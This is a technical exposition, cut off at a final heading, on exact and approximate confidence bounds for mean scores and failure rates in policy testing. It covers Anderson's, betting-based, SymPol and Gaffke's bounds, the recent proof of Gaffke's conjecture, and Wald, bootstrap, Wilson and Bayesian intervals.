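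After 2 failures in 100 runs, however, the lowest scores are 0, and Anderson's bound is 14.2%, the same as Hoeffding's. Anderson used the exact value of ε for each sample size instead of Massart's formula, but this lowers the bound only to 14.1%.

The band is equally wide everywhere, although the data determine some parts of the distribution much better than others. When 98 of 100 runs score 0, the band allows the true probability of a 0 to be as low as 85.8%, while the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 93.8%. Others have tried bands of different shapes, but Phan and colleagues note that none of those they reviewed improves on Anderson's for every sample. In Thomas's trials, a version of Anderson's bound was one of the two bounds that were never wrong.

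Anderson's bound is also looser than it could be when scores hardly vary. If a policy leaves exactly 2% of its task undone in every one of 100 runs, the bound is 14.0%, because the worst distribution in the band puts 12.2% of the probability on total failure. Empirical Bernstein gives 10.7% for the same scores. With 1,000 runs divided between 0.4 and 0.6, Anderson's bound is 52.3% and empirical Bernstein's is 51.7%. At small sample sizes, though, Anderson's bound is usually the tighter of the two.

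### Simulating the worst distribution

No bound with guaranteed coverage was known to beat Anderson's on every sample until 2021, when Phan and colleagues published a family of bounds, one of which does so or ties. Their starting point is that for a continuous distribution, the values F(X₁), …, F(Xₙ) behave like n random numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1. If an analyst knew these values, a staircase through them would give a distribution function that is nowhere above F, and the mean of that staircase would be at least μ. For scores y and random numbers u, both sorted in ascending order, the mean of the staircase is

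m(y, u) = 1 − [ u₁(y₂ − y₁) + u₂(y₃ − y₂) + … + uₙ(1 − yₙ) ].

The analyst doesn't know the values F(Xᵢ), but can simulate them. The method works as follows:

1. Before the test, choose a function T that ranks samples from low to high, such as the sample mean or the average squared score.
2. Draw n random numbers from 0 to 1 and sort them.
3. Among all conceivable samples y that T ranks no higher than the observed one, find the largest m(y, u).
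4. Repeat the last two steps, for example 10,000 times, and take the 95% quantile of the results.

To prove coverage, Phan and colleagues show that the probability of drawing a sample ranked no higher than the observed one is at most the probability that the simulated maximum in step 3 reaches μ. If the bound is below μ, the simulated maximum reaches μ with probability at most δ, so the observed sample must be among the lowest-ranked samples, which together have probability at most δ. The proof works for any T that the analyst chooses before seeing the scores.

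The bound's tightness depends on the choice of T. If T is Anderson's bound, the new bound is never looser than Anderson's, and it can be tighter because it uses both ends of the range. Anderson's bound uses only the upper end, because it moves probability up to 1. When the lower end is unknown, the two bounds coincide. In simulations on three distributions, using the average squared score as T gave substantially tighter bounds than Anderson's. For scores known to be either 0 or 1, using the sample mean as T gives the Clopper–Pearson bound.

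Step 3 is a linear program when T is linear, and computing a bound for 50 runs with 10,000 repetitions takes a few seconds. The analyst has to allow for simulation error. An older exact bound by Fienberg, Neter and Leitch (1977) also has attractive properties, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of possible scores. Gaffke's bound is simpler because it skips step 3 and uses m(y, u) for the observed scores alone, but in 2021 nobody had proved that it was valid.

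### Betting against a candidate mean

Betting methods test each candidate value m for the mean with a game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and suspects that the true mean is below m. Before each run, the gambler stakes a share λ of the current wealth on a low score. The payout odds are fair if the mean really is m. After n runs, the gambler's wealth is

Wₙ(m) = [ 1 − λ₁ + λ₁ · (1 − X₁)/(1 − m) ] · … · [ 1 − λₙ + λₙ · (1 − Xₙ)/(1 − m) ].

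Each λ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on earlier scores, but not on the score being bet on. Papers usually write each factor in the equivalent form 1 + ℓ(X − m), where ℓ = −λ/(1 − m).

Suppose the candidate failure rate is 10%. A gambler who stakes 80% of current wealth on success in every run gains 8.9% after each success and loses 80% after each failure. If the true rate is 10%, the gains and losses cancel out on average. But after 98 successes and 2 failures, the gambler has about 168 times the starting wealth. Staking 50% would have multiplied the starting wealth by about 50, and staking everything would have bankrupted the gambler at the first failure.

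The guarantee again comes from Markov's inequality. In the game for the true mean, each factor has an expected value of 1 whatever the gambler stakes, so the expected final wealth is 1 and the probability that it reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The analyst rejects every candidate m for which the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence. The upper bound is the highest candidate not rejected, so it can be below the true mean only if the true mean was rejected, which happens with probability at most δ.

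Hoeffding's bound comes from an unfair version of this game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that Hoeffding's proof amounts to multiplying the wealth by exp(h(m − X) − h²/8) in every run, with the same h throughout. This factor averages at most 1, and usually less, so the gambler usually loses money on average even when the candidate is correct. For a policy with a true failure rate of 2%, the expected wealth after 100 runs of Hoeffding's game is about 0.06. The gambler therefore needs far stronger evidence to reach 20. The fair game removes this expected loss, so only the size of the stake remains to be chosen.

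A useful answer comes from approximating the logarithm of the wealth. Write S for the sum of m − Xᵢ over all runs and V for the sum of its squares. With a constant bet ℓ, written here as a positive number, the log-wealth is roughly ℓS − ℓ²V/2. The best bet in hindsight is S/V, but a gambler cannot know S in advance, and betting twice the ideal amount brings the growth down to zero. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore suggest betting as if the candidate were a borderline case, one where the best bet would only just reach the target. This gives

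ℓ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / V ),

which requires an estimate of V only. The average squared deviation settles down after a moderate number of runs. The average of m − X, by contrast, is about as small as its own chance variation when the candidate is close to borderline.

Because the stakes depend on earlier scores, the bound depends on the order of the runs. For independent runs, the analyst can shuffle the scores many times and average the final wealth over all the shuffles. In a fair game, this average still has an expected value of at most 1, so the guarantee still holds. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that averaging neither helped nor hurt in a related interval. But with averaging, the guarantee holds only at the end of the game, and no longer at every moment as it does in ordinary betting.

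### Recalculating the stakes

A gambler needs a wealth of only 1/δ (20 when δ = 0.05) to reject a candidate mean, so the betting strategy should aim for that target rather than for as much wealth as possible. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, noticed that the usual strategies waste wealth in two ways. They keep betting after reaching the target and may then fall back below it. They also finish many games with a moderate wealth, which fails to reject the candidate just as bankruptcy would. If every game ended with a wealth of either 0 or 1/δ, a fair game would reject the true mean with probability exactly δ, which uses all of the permitted error.

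Their remedy is to recalculate the bet before each run from the current wealth W and the number of runs left. Hoeffding's constant becomes

h = √( 8 ln(1/(δW)) / (n − t + 1) )

before run t, and the gambler stops once W reaches 1/δ. A gambler who has fallen behind with few runs left bets aggressively. Voráček and Orabona proved that this version rejects every candidate that the ordinary Hoeffding test rejects, and sometimes more. At each step, the recalculated bet minimizes the evidence still needed to reach the target, so the total requirement can only fall. The same change improves Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities. In one simulated test of 1,000 runs, the ordinary Bernstein version reached the required wealth and later lost it, while the modified version had already stopped.

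The full STaR-Bets method applies this recalculation to the fair game and uses a running estimate of V that is deliberately too high at first, which keeps early bets small. In experiments on failure indicators, it often gave tighter bounds than Clopper–Pearson, which is possible because it uses the order of the runs as well as the number of failures. Once the number of failures is fixed, the order gives no information about the failure rate, so it works like a random draw. The method therefore gains tightness in the same way as the randomized Clopper–Pearson bound. It also has the same kind of drawback, since a developer could reorder the runs until the policy passes, so a certifier would need to fix the order in advance.

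Voráček and Orabona also proved that, without the recalculation, their betting rule gives a bound whose distance from the sample mean is close to σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) in large samples. They call this width optimal, which is correct in the limit of very small δ, but at 95% confidence it is 2.45 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a normal bound. How much the recalculation narrows this gap is an open theoretical question.

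### Choosing the stake in hindsight

Choosing the constant stake λ that would have made the most money, after seeing all the scores, would be simpler, and the result would not depend on the order of the runs. But the best of many fair games is not a fair game, so the simple proof from Markov's inequality fails. Earlier work corrected for this by raising the wealth the gambler must reach. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) derives one such correction from previous results, which raises the required log-wealth from ln(1/δ) to ln(1/δ) + ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2. For 100 runs at 95% confidence, the gambler would need a wealth of about 400 instead of 20, and the upper bound after 2 failures would be 11.0%.

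Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that no correction is needed when the number of runs is fixed, and proved it for one and two runs. Gaffke stated a stronger version in 2005. Ming and colleagues proved both in 2026, and Zhu and Duchi proved the result independently using a different method. The bound is therefore exact with the original target of 20.

Ming and colleagues start their proof by writing Eᵢ for (1 − Xᵢ)/(1 − m), the return in run i on one unit of wealth when all of it is staked. Let Aₖ be the average of all products of k different Eᵢ, with A₀ = 1. For a constant stake λ, the wealth multiplies out to a weighted average of A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, with the binomial probabilities for λ as weights. The wealth therefore cannot exceed the largest Aₖ, even if the gambler picks λ in hindsight. The remaining step is to show that the largest Aₖ reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

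The sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ is not quite a fair game, because its current value can reveal that the next one is higher. Suppose two runs each return 0 or 2 with equal probability. If A₁ is 2, both runs returned 2, so A₂ is certain to be 4. But the standard proof that a fair game rarely reaches a high target considers only players who continue while their wealth is still low, and for them the sequence does not rise on average. Ming and colleagues show that this holds for any number of runs, and that this weaker kind of fairness, which defines a "demi-supermartingale", is enough for the guarantee.

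Zhu and Duchi instead start with a stake of δ and add a bet on each run, where the bet on run i may depend on all the other runs, including later ones. They construct these bets so that the total payoff is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the test rejects the candidate. If the candidate is correct, the bets gain nothing on average, so the expected payoff is at most δ. The probability of a rejection is therefore also at most δ.

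Both proofs allow some dependence between runs, but not the kind that ordinary betting allows. Ming and colleagues give an example with two runs in which the first returns 2 or 0 with equal probability. After a 2, the second run returns 1; after a 0, it returns 8 with probability 1/8 and otherwise 0. A gambler who chooses stakes as the game goes on has at most a 1/2 probability of doubling the starting wealth, but the probability is 9/16 if the stake is chosen in hindsight.

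For failure indicators, the best stake in hindsight is λ = 1 − X̄/m, and the resulting wealth is exactly e^(n · kl(X̄, m)). The optimized-betting bound therefore equals the relative-entropy form of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives 7.5% after 2 failures. For graded scores, the logarithm of the wealth is also n times a relative entropy, in this case the smallest between the observed distribution of scores and any distribution on the range with a mean of at least m. A candidate mean stays within the bound if some distribution with that mean fits the whole sample reasonably well, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses only the sample mean.

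In the graded test, the best strategy is to stake all the wealth on every run, because no run scores near the maximum, which would cause bankruptcy. The betting bound is 52.5%, compared with 57.3% for Anderson and 62.2% for Hoeffding. For the policy that leaves exactly 2% of the task undone in all 100 runs, the betting bound is 4.9%.

The proof by Ming and colleagues also leads to a slightly tighter bound that needs no search over stakes. They use the largest Aₖ itself as the test statistic and call the result SymPol, after the symmetric polynomials that define it. The one-sided upper bound is

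U = 1 − max over k from 1 to n of [ δ · Aₖ(1 − X₁, …, 1 − Xₙ) ]^(1/k),

where Aₖ is now the average product of k of the values 1 − Xᵢ. After 2 failures in 100 runs, the maximum occurs at k = 74 and the bound is 7.44%, compared with 7.47% for optimized betting. SymPol is also valid when independent runs have different means, as in a test that mixes easy and hard tasks, and then bounds the average of those means.

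Zhu and Duchi's method of proof led them to another test, which extends Clopper–Pearson to any nonnegative score. They proved that an analyst can report the smaller of the p-values from this test and the optimized-betting test without breaking the guarantee. They also showed that, in large samples, the new test is the best possible for detecting a mean just beyond the threshold, while optimized betting is not.

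Ming and colleagues prove that √n times the width of the two-sided optimized-betting interval approaches 2σ√(2 ln(2/δ)) as the number of runs n grows, and the SymPol interval has the same limit. At 95% confidence, this limit is 39% larger than the normal interval's, so more runs do not remove the gap. In a later paper, they show that Gaffke's p-value is never larger than SymPol's on the same sample, so Gaffke's interval always lies inside the SymPol interval.

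## Gaffke's interval: Clopper–Pearson extended to any bounded score

Gaffke's method computes a bound from randomly weighted averages of the scores. It needs no betting strategy or variance estimate. For two decades, its main weakness was that nobody could prove its coverage.

### Averaging with random weights

An analyst who wants a 95% upper bound on the mean of n scores between 0 and 1 takes these steps:

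1. Add a score of 1 to the sample. For a failure rate or a cost, this is the worst possible score.
2. Draw n random numbers evenly from 0 to 1. They cut the range into n + 1 gaps, whose lengths add up to 1.
3. Average the n + 1 scores, using the gap lengths as weights.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and take the 95% quantile of the averages.

The gap lengths D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ follow the uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which all sets of n + 1 nonnegative weights that sum to 1 are equally likely. The simulation only approximates the bound. Its exact value U is the 1 − δ quantile of

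T = D₀ + D₁X₁ + … + DₙXₙ,

where the scores stay fixed and only the weights vary. For a lower bound, the analyst adds a score of 0 instead, and L is the δ quantile of

S = D₁X₁ + … + DₙXₙ.

A two-sided interval uses δ/2 at each end.

When every score is 0 or 1, T is D₀ plus the total weight of the failures, so with k failures it is the sum of k + 1 gaps. The gaps are interchangeable, so T has the same distribution as the sum of the first k + 1 gaps, which is the (k + 1)th smallest of the n random numbers. By the earlier beta formula, the 1 − δ quantile of this distribution is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. For the lower bound, the added 0 contributes nothing, so S is the sum of k gaps, and its δ quantile is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound.

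In the graded test, where 50 runs score 0.4 and 50 score 0.6, Gaffke's upper bound is 52.3%, compared with 52.5% for optimized betting and 57.3% for Anderson's method. The normal bound is 51.6%. Gaffke's bound is higher than the normal bound mostly because of the added score, which has an average weight of 1/101 and raises the average of T by about half a percentage point. With more runs, this effect shrinks faster than the width of the interval.

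### Thirty runs with the same score

Suppose a policy scores 0.9 in each of 30 runs, and the developer wants a 95% lower bound on its mean score. Since all the scores are equal, S is 0.9 times their total weight, or 0.9 × (1 − D₀). The total weight is at most t only if D₀, the first gap, is at least 1 − t long. All 30 random numbers must then fall above 1 − t, which has probability t³⁰. Setting t³⁰ to 0.05 gives

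L = 0.9 × 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.81.

Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.68 for the same runs. The sample standard deviation is zero, so Student's t gives 0.9, which is too optimistic. A policy that scores 0.9 in 95% of runs and 0 in the rest has a true mean of 0.855, but it has a 21% chance of scoring 0.9 in all 30 runs.

An argument in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) implies that no exact method without added randomness can give a higher lower bound than Gaffke's for this sample of thirty scores of 0.9. A policy that scores 0.9 with probability q and otherwise 0 has a mean of 0.9q. It produces thirty scores of 0.9 with probability q³⁰, which is more than 5% if q is above 0.905. A method that returned 0.83 for this sample would be wrong more than 5% of the time for a policy with q = 0.91, whose mean is 0.819.

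The 95% upper bound from the same runs is 1 − 0.1 × 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.91. It is much closer to 0.9 than the lower bound is, because an untested run could score at most 0.1 higher but up to 0.9 lower.

### A conjecture from 2005

The method began as a test of whether a mean exceeds a given value m. Let K be the probability, over the random weights, that S is at most m. The test rejects the claim that the mean is at most m if K ≤ δ, because a small K means that nearly all the weighted averages are above m, even with the added 0. The lower bound L is the value of m above which the test no longer rejects. The bound is therefore exact if K is a valid p-value, meaning that whenever the true mean is at most m, K is at most δ with probability at most δ.

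Gaffke proposed K in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean* (2005) and compared it with two statistics that Wang and Zhao had studied, W and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the reciprocal of the optimized-betting wealth. K is never smaller than W and never larger than the likelihood ratio. Gaffke had already shown that W is not a valid p-value for three or more runs, but that did not determine whether K is valid. A proof that K is valid would also prove that the likelihood ratio is valid, since a larger p-value rejects less often.

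Gaffke proved that K is valid for two runs, even if their distributions differ, and checked this numerically for up to 15. He also showed that the test has the right error rate in the limit of many identically distributed runs. On this evidence, he conjectured that K is valid for any number of runs.

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) derived the same bound in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* and learned of Gaffke's work only after publishing. They started from the staircase that Phan and colleagues later used. Computing it requires, for each observed score, the share of all possible runs that score no higher. These shares are unknown, so they substituted random numbers and took the 1 − δ quantile of the resulting means. This is Gaffke's T, with the steps between the random numbers as weights.

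This reasoning does not guarantee that the bound covers the true mean in 95% of tests. In a real test, an unusually low score has a small share, but the simulation keeps the observed scores and draws new shares without regard to them. Learned-Miller and Thomas proved coverage only for scores that take two values, one of which is the top of the range. For other scores they had only simulations, all consistent with the conjecture. In 2021, Phan and colleagues guaranteed coverage by adding a search over other samples, but this made the bound looser and harder to compute.

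### The proof

With a single run, the conjecture reduces to Markov's inequality. The weight on the score X is then uniform on [0, 1], so K = m/X when X > m. K is therefore at most δ when X ≥ m/δ, which has probability at most δ by Markov's inequality. At δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.05X, so a single perfect run supports only the claim that the mean is at least 5%.

The conjecture is also easy to prove if all runs share the same two possible scores. If these are 0 and b, K is the binomial p-value. If the lower score is some a above 0, an analyst who knew a could subtract it and use the binomial test. *The Gaffke Conjecture*, a set of notes written before the general proof, shows that K is never smaller than the p-value from that test, so a test based on K rejects no more often and is also valid.

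Vlassis and Thomas proved the general case in July 2026. Part of their proof comes from Gaffke, who had reduced the problem to runs with two possible scores each, one below m and one above, and a mean of exactly m. This is enough because any distribution with mean m is a mixture of such two-score distributions and the constant m. For example, a score that is equally likely to be 0, m or 2m is the constant m with probability 1/3 and a fair coin flip between 0 and 2m with probability 2/3. Each run's score can therefore be drawn in two steps, first choosing one of these distributions and then drawing the score from it. If the test wrongly rejects with probability at most δ whichever distributions are chosen, it does so with probability at most δ overall. A distribution with a mean below m is no harder, since raising its scores until the mean reaches m cannot make rejection less likely.

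After the reduction, n runs have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, one for each set of runs that could get the high score. If the test rejects for one set, it also rejects for every set that contains it, because higher scores lower K. It remains to show that the sets for which the test rejects have a total probability of at most δ. The short proof for Clopper–Pearson works when all runs are alike, because then only the number of high scores matters. That number is not enough when the runs differ, since a high score in one run can be much stronger evidence than a high score in another.

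For this step, Vlassis and Thomas use an auxiliary distribution on a chain of sets, each containing the one before it. In *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables*, Fu, Han and colleagues (2026) identify it as the distribution behind the Lovász extension, a tool from optimization that turns a function of sets into a function of continuous variables. To draw a set from this distribution, one gives each run a number between 0 and 1, draws one random threshold, and selects all runs whose numbers are above it. Because the same threshold applies to every run, the possible sets are nested, and at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ subsets of runs can occur.

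Fu and colleagues also formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean as part of their own result. They used the theorem to prove that if independent nonnegative random variables each have a mean of at most 1, their sum is less than its expected value plus 1 with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. This is the best-known form of a conjecture that Uriel Feige published in 2004. The best previous general bound was 18%.

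ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found the initial proof, which treats K as a volume. The possible weights form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and K is the fraction of its volume on one side of a flat cut. When the means are all 1 and the total is at least 1 above its expected value, a classical theorem on cuts near the center of gravity shows that this fraction is at most 1 − 1/e. By the theorem of Vlassis and Thomas, the probability that K is at most 1 − 1/e is itself no more than 1 − 1/e.

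### What the theorem assumes

The exact statement is that if X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and nonnegative, each with mean at most m, then P( K ≤ δ ) ≤ δ for every n and every δ from 0 to 1. The runs do not need to have the same distribution. A lower bound requires knowing only the minimum of the range, and an upper bound only the maximum.

The condition that each mean be at most m matters when the runs have different means. Bissias and Learned-Miller point out that the lower bound then covers the largest mean, not the average. An upper bound is guaranteed only to be above the smallest mean, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a developer runs a policy once on each of 100 fixed tasks, and it fails 1% of the time on half of them and 20% of the time on the others. The theorem guarantees an upper bound above 1%, but the developer cares about the average failure rate of 10.5%. Choosing each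 run's task independently at random solves this because every run then has a mean of 10.5%. The SymPol bound covers the average even for fixed tasks.

### Three kinds of efficiency

Ming and colleagues compared the width of Gaffke's interval with the best possible width as the number of runs grows. Which limit applies depends on how quickly the error level falls meanwhile.

As the sample grows with the error level fixed, the interval becomes as narrow as the normal interval whenever the distribution has some spread. At 95% confidence, each endpoint of the two-sided interval ends up 1.96 standard errors from the sample mean, compared with 2.72 for optimized betting and SymPol. Splitting the error level equally between the two ends gives the narrowest interval in this limit. If the scores do not vary, the width shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

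In the second case, the error level q at each end falls toward zero, but more slowly than exponentially in n. The distance from the true mean to each endpoint is then close to σ√(2 ln(1/q)/n), the width that Voráček and Orabona called optimal. Ming and colleagues proved that, for any other interval with the same guarantee, the probability that this distance is smaller by a fixed percentage tends to zero.

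In the third case, the error level falls exponentially as the sample grows, so the interval does not shrink to a point. For example, if no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 12.9% after 100 runs at an error level of one in a million, and also after 200 runs at one in a trillion. Gaffke's interval again approaches the best possible limits, which depend on the relative entropy between the true distribution and distributions with other means. SymPol and optimized betting reach the same limits, but Ming and colleagues know of no other interval that is efficient in all three cases.

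These results are about limits, and for graded scores Gaffke's test is still conservative at moderate sample sizes. Ming and colleagues simulated samples of 30 exponentially distributed scores and tested at the 5% level whether the mean was above 1. When the true mean was exactly 1, Gaffke's test rejected in 2.7% of samples and SymPol in 0.8%. When it was 1.2, Gaffke's test detected the difference in 19% of samples and SymPol in 9%. Most of this advantage comes from Gaffke's test having an error rate closer to the permitted 5%. After Ming and colleagues adjusted both tests to an actual error rate of 5%, the tests detected the difference about equally often.

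### Room for improvement

Ming and colleagues proved that, for two or more runs, another exact method gives an interval that is never wider than Gaffke's and sometimes narrower. For two runs, they found the only rule that improves on Gaffke's p-value K wherever possible and cannot itself be improved. For example, if one score is half the tested mean and the other is twice it, K is 0.667 and the improved p-value is 0.618.

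For three or more runs, they constructed an improved 95% interval that differs from Gaffke's only on unusual samples, such as when one score is about 56 times as high as most of the others. Even then the gain is small, and they consider it mainly of theoretical interest.

A lower bound ranks samples from those that suggest a low mean to those that suggest a high one. Bissias and Learned-Miller proved that no exact lower bound with the same ranking as Gaffke's is higher than Gaffke's on any sample, so any improvement has to rank samples differently. Their proof generalizes the example of 30 equal scores. For any sample, they take the sample of equal scores that has the same Gaffke bound, and consider policies that score either that value or 0. If a bound with the same ranking were any higher, it would exceed the true mean too often for some policy of this kind.

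### A binomial p-value that tolerates some dependence

Zhu and Duchi's extension of Clopper–Pearson needs a weaker form of independence than Gaffke's test does. It requires only that each run's expected score is at most m given the scores of all the other runs. The other scores can carry information about a run, such as how widely its score could vary, as long as they never raise its expected score above m. No one has proved that Gaffke's K remains valid under this condition.

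Zhu and Duchi began with scores of 0 or b, for which the binomial p-value is a ratio of two integrals. They noticed that the function inside the integrals also makes sense for other scores. Divide all scores by m, so that the tested mean is 1, and let M be the highest score. Leave out one run with that score and define, for the remaining runs,

G(s) = the product of all factors 1 + s(Xᵢ − 1).

This is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes a share s on a high score in every remaining run. Negative values of s are bets on low scores. The p-value is

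p = A₋ / (A₋ + A₊),

where A₋ is the area under G from −1/(M − 1) to 0 and A₊ is the area from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the largest bet on low scores that could not leave the gambler in debt. If most scores are above the tested mean, betting on high scores pays better, so A₊ is much larger than A₋ and p is small. If no score is above the tested mean, p is 1.

The proof of validity uses the same kind of bets as Zhu and Duchi's proof for optimized betting. Here the bet on run i is the smaller of (1 − δ)A₋ and δA₊, with both areas calculated only from the other runs.

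Either this p-value or the one from optimized betting can be the smaller. For four scores of 2 and four of 3, Zhu and Duchi report 0.00091 for the binomial version and 0.00077 for betting. For six scores of 0 and two of 5, the binomial version gives 0.50 and betting gives 0.94. An analyst may use the smaller of the two, as the previous section explained. Gaffke's K equals the smaller value in both examples. If all scores are at least m, K is the p-value from staking everything on every run, and if all scores are either 0 or some value b, K is the binomial p-value. When the runs are independent, these examples give no reason to prefer the newer test, but it is safer if the analyst can defend only the weaker condition.

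### Computing the endpoints

Simulating the weights takes a few lines of code, but with 10,000 draws the actual error level of a 95% bound can easily be off by 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Simulation is impractical for much smaller error levels. Abraham calculates that estimating a tail probability of 5 in 10 million to ten digits would take about 2 × 10²⁶ draws.

An exact formula exists. Write a₀, …, aₙ for the n + 1 scores, including the added one. If they are all different, the probability that the weighted average is at most t is

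F(t) = the sum, over all aᵢ below t, of (t − aᵢ)ⁿ / ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (aⱼ − aᵢ),

where the denominator is the product of the differences between aᵢ and every other score. The endpoint is the t at which F(t) has the required value. The derivative of F is a B-spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at the scores.

The formula is numerically unstable because its terms can be huge and have alternating signs. For the 100 scores 0.01, 0.02, …, 1 with a 0 added, F(0.5) is exactly 0.5 by symmetry, but the largest terms in the sum are about 4 × 10¹⁵. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so the rounding error can be as large as the answer. Nearly equal scores make the problem worse because they make the denominators tiny, and the formula applies to repeated scores only as a limit. Ming and colleagues avoid the formula by constructing the B-spline with a stable method,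 integrating it and finding the endpoint by bisection.

Abraham's method replaces the formula with an integral. The Dirichlet weights have the same distribution as n + 1 independent exponential random numbers E₀, …, Eₙ, each divided by their total. The weighted average is therefore at most t exactly when

(a₀ − t)E₀ + (a₁ − t)E₁ + … + (aₙ − t)Eₙ ≤ 0,

since the total cancels. This is a sum of independent terms, and its moment generating function, the average of e raised to s times the sum, is a simple product. A standard inversion formula recovers the probability by integrating this function along a vertical line in the complex plane.

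Abraham integrates along the line through the saddle point, the value of s at which the moment generating function is smallest. Several other lines would give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but on most of them large positive and negative contributions would cancel. On the line through the saddle point, the integrand is about as large as the probability itself, so even very small probabilities have a small relative error. The program splits the line into panels that double in length and integrates each with a 12-point rule. It then finds the endpoint with Newton's method, usually in two or three steps. Equal scores share one term, so the computing time depends on the number of different scores, not the number of runs. Abraham has not proved a bound on the numerical error, but in 40,000 random problems the endpoints always agreed with the reference calculations to within the stated tolerance.

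## Approximate bounds: the normal approximation, Student's t and the bootstrap

Exact bounds must hold even for the worst distribution on the range. Approximate bounds estimate the sampling error from the sample, which assumes that the observed scores are typical of the policy. They are simple and often accurate, but they can fail badly when rare scores strongly affect the mean.

### Estimating the sampling error from the sample

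The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent scores has an approximately normal distribution around μ, with standard deviation σ/√n. If this were exact, the sample mean X̄ would fall more than 1.645σ/√n below μ in 5% of tests. The analyst doesn't know σ, so the normal bound, also called the Wald bound, uses the sample standard deviation σ̂:

U = X̄ + z · σ̂/√n,

where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.645 at 95% confidence. The bound is approximate in two places, since X̄ is only roughly normal and σ̂ is only an estimate of σ. For 2 failures in 100 runs, σ̂ is 0.14, so the bound is 2% + 1.645 × 1.4%, or 4.3%. After a test without failures, it is 0%.

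Student's t bound deals with the second problem by replacing z with a larger number, the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At 95% confidence, this quantile is 2.13 for 5 runs, 1.70 for 30 and 1.66 for 100. The bound is exact if the scores are normal, because the sample variance is then independent of the sample mean and follows a known distribution. Scores between 0 and 1 are never exactly normal. For failure indicators, the sample mean determines the sample variance, so a test with too few failures also gives too small a variance, and the t bound does not correct for this.

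The percentile bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with a simulation:

1. Draw n scores from the sample at random, with replacement.
2. Compute their mean.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000, and take the 1 − δ quantile of the means.

The bootstrap is approximate because it uses the sample in place of the true distribution, so a score that did not occur in the test cannot occur in the simulation. For 2 failures in 100 runs, the bound is 5%, but a simulation with 10,000 repetitions gives 4% about a third of the time. This happens because the number of failures in a resample is a whole number and the quantile lies close to the jump between 4 and 5.

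The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa) uses the same simulated means but picks a different quantile. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function. The bias term z₀ is Φ⁻¹ of the share of simulated means below X̄, and the acceleration a is the sample skewness divided by 6√n. The bound is the quantile at level

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) ),

which is the ordinary 1 − δ quantile if z₀ and a are both zero. The reasoning assumes that some change of scale would make the estimate nearly normal, with a bias and a changing spread that these two numbers describe. Both numbers come from the same sample, so they cannot correct for scores that the sample missed.

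BCa also works poorly when many simulated means are equal. With 2 failures in 100 runs, 27% of the simulated means equal the sample mean, X̄ = 2%. The bound is 4% if the analyst counts only means strictly below X̄, as the pseudocode in Thomas's dissertation does, and 6% if the analyst also counts half of the ties.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

For failure rates, there is no need to estimate the variance separately, since each candidate rate p has a known variance, p(1 − p). Wilson's interval, published in 1927, keeps every candidate that lies within z of its own standard errors of the observed rate. The upper end is

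U = [ X̄ + z²/(2n) + z√( X̄(1 − X̄)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives 5.9% after 2 failures and 2.6% after none. The only approximation left is the normal distribution, but it can still make the bound fail too often. A policy with a true failure rate just above 2.6% completes 100 runs without a failure 6.9% of the time, and the bound is then too low. This is the worst case for policies that fail less than half the time.

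The two-sided 95% version falls further short of its stated coverage. When the true failure rate is 0.17%, the interval contains it only 84% of the time, because a single failure in 100 runs puts the lower end at 0.18%. These errors all overstate the failure rate, so they would not lead a certifier to approve an unsafe policy.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior and k failures in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and its 95% quantile is the upper end of a one-sided credible interval. Given the prior and the data, the failure rate is below this value with probability 95%, which is how people often misinterpret a confidence bound.

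A credible interval is also right 95% of the time on average over policies drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for each policy. How much this matters depends on the prior. With a uniform prior, the upper bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with one more successful run, so it is only slightly too low: 6.1% after 2 failures and 2.92% after none. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), the bound after a test without failures is only 1.9%, which is wrong 13% of the time for a policy that fails in 2% of runs. A developer who chooses the prior Beta(1, 299) has an upper bound of 1% before the first run.

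For graded scores, the Bayesian bootstrap averages the observed scores with random Dirichlet weights. Gaffke's method does the same but also includes the worst possible score. Because the Bayesian bootstrap leaves that score out, its bound after a test with no failures is 0%, the same as the Wald bound.

The following table compares the methods on the two earlier tests and on a test without failures:

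| 95% upper bound | 0 failures in 100 | 2 failures in 100 | 50 runs at 0.4, 50 at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 4.3% | 51.6% |
| Student's t | 0% | 4.3% | 51.7% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% | 5% | 51.6% |
| BCa | undefined | 4% or 6% | 51.4% or 51.6% |
| Wilson | 2.6% | 5.9% | only for 0/1 scores |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.9% | 6.1% | needs a different prior |
| Gaffke (exact) | 2.95% | 6.2% | 52.3% |

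### Events that the sample misses

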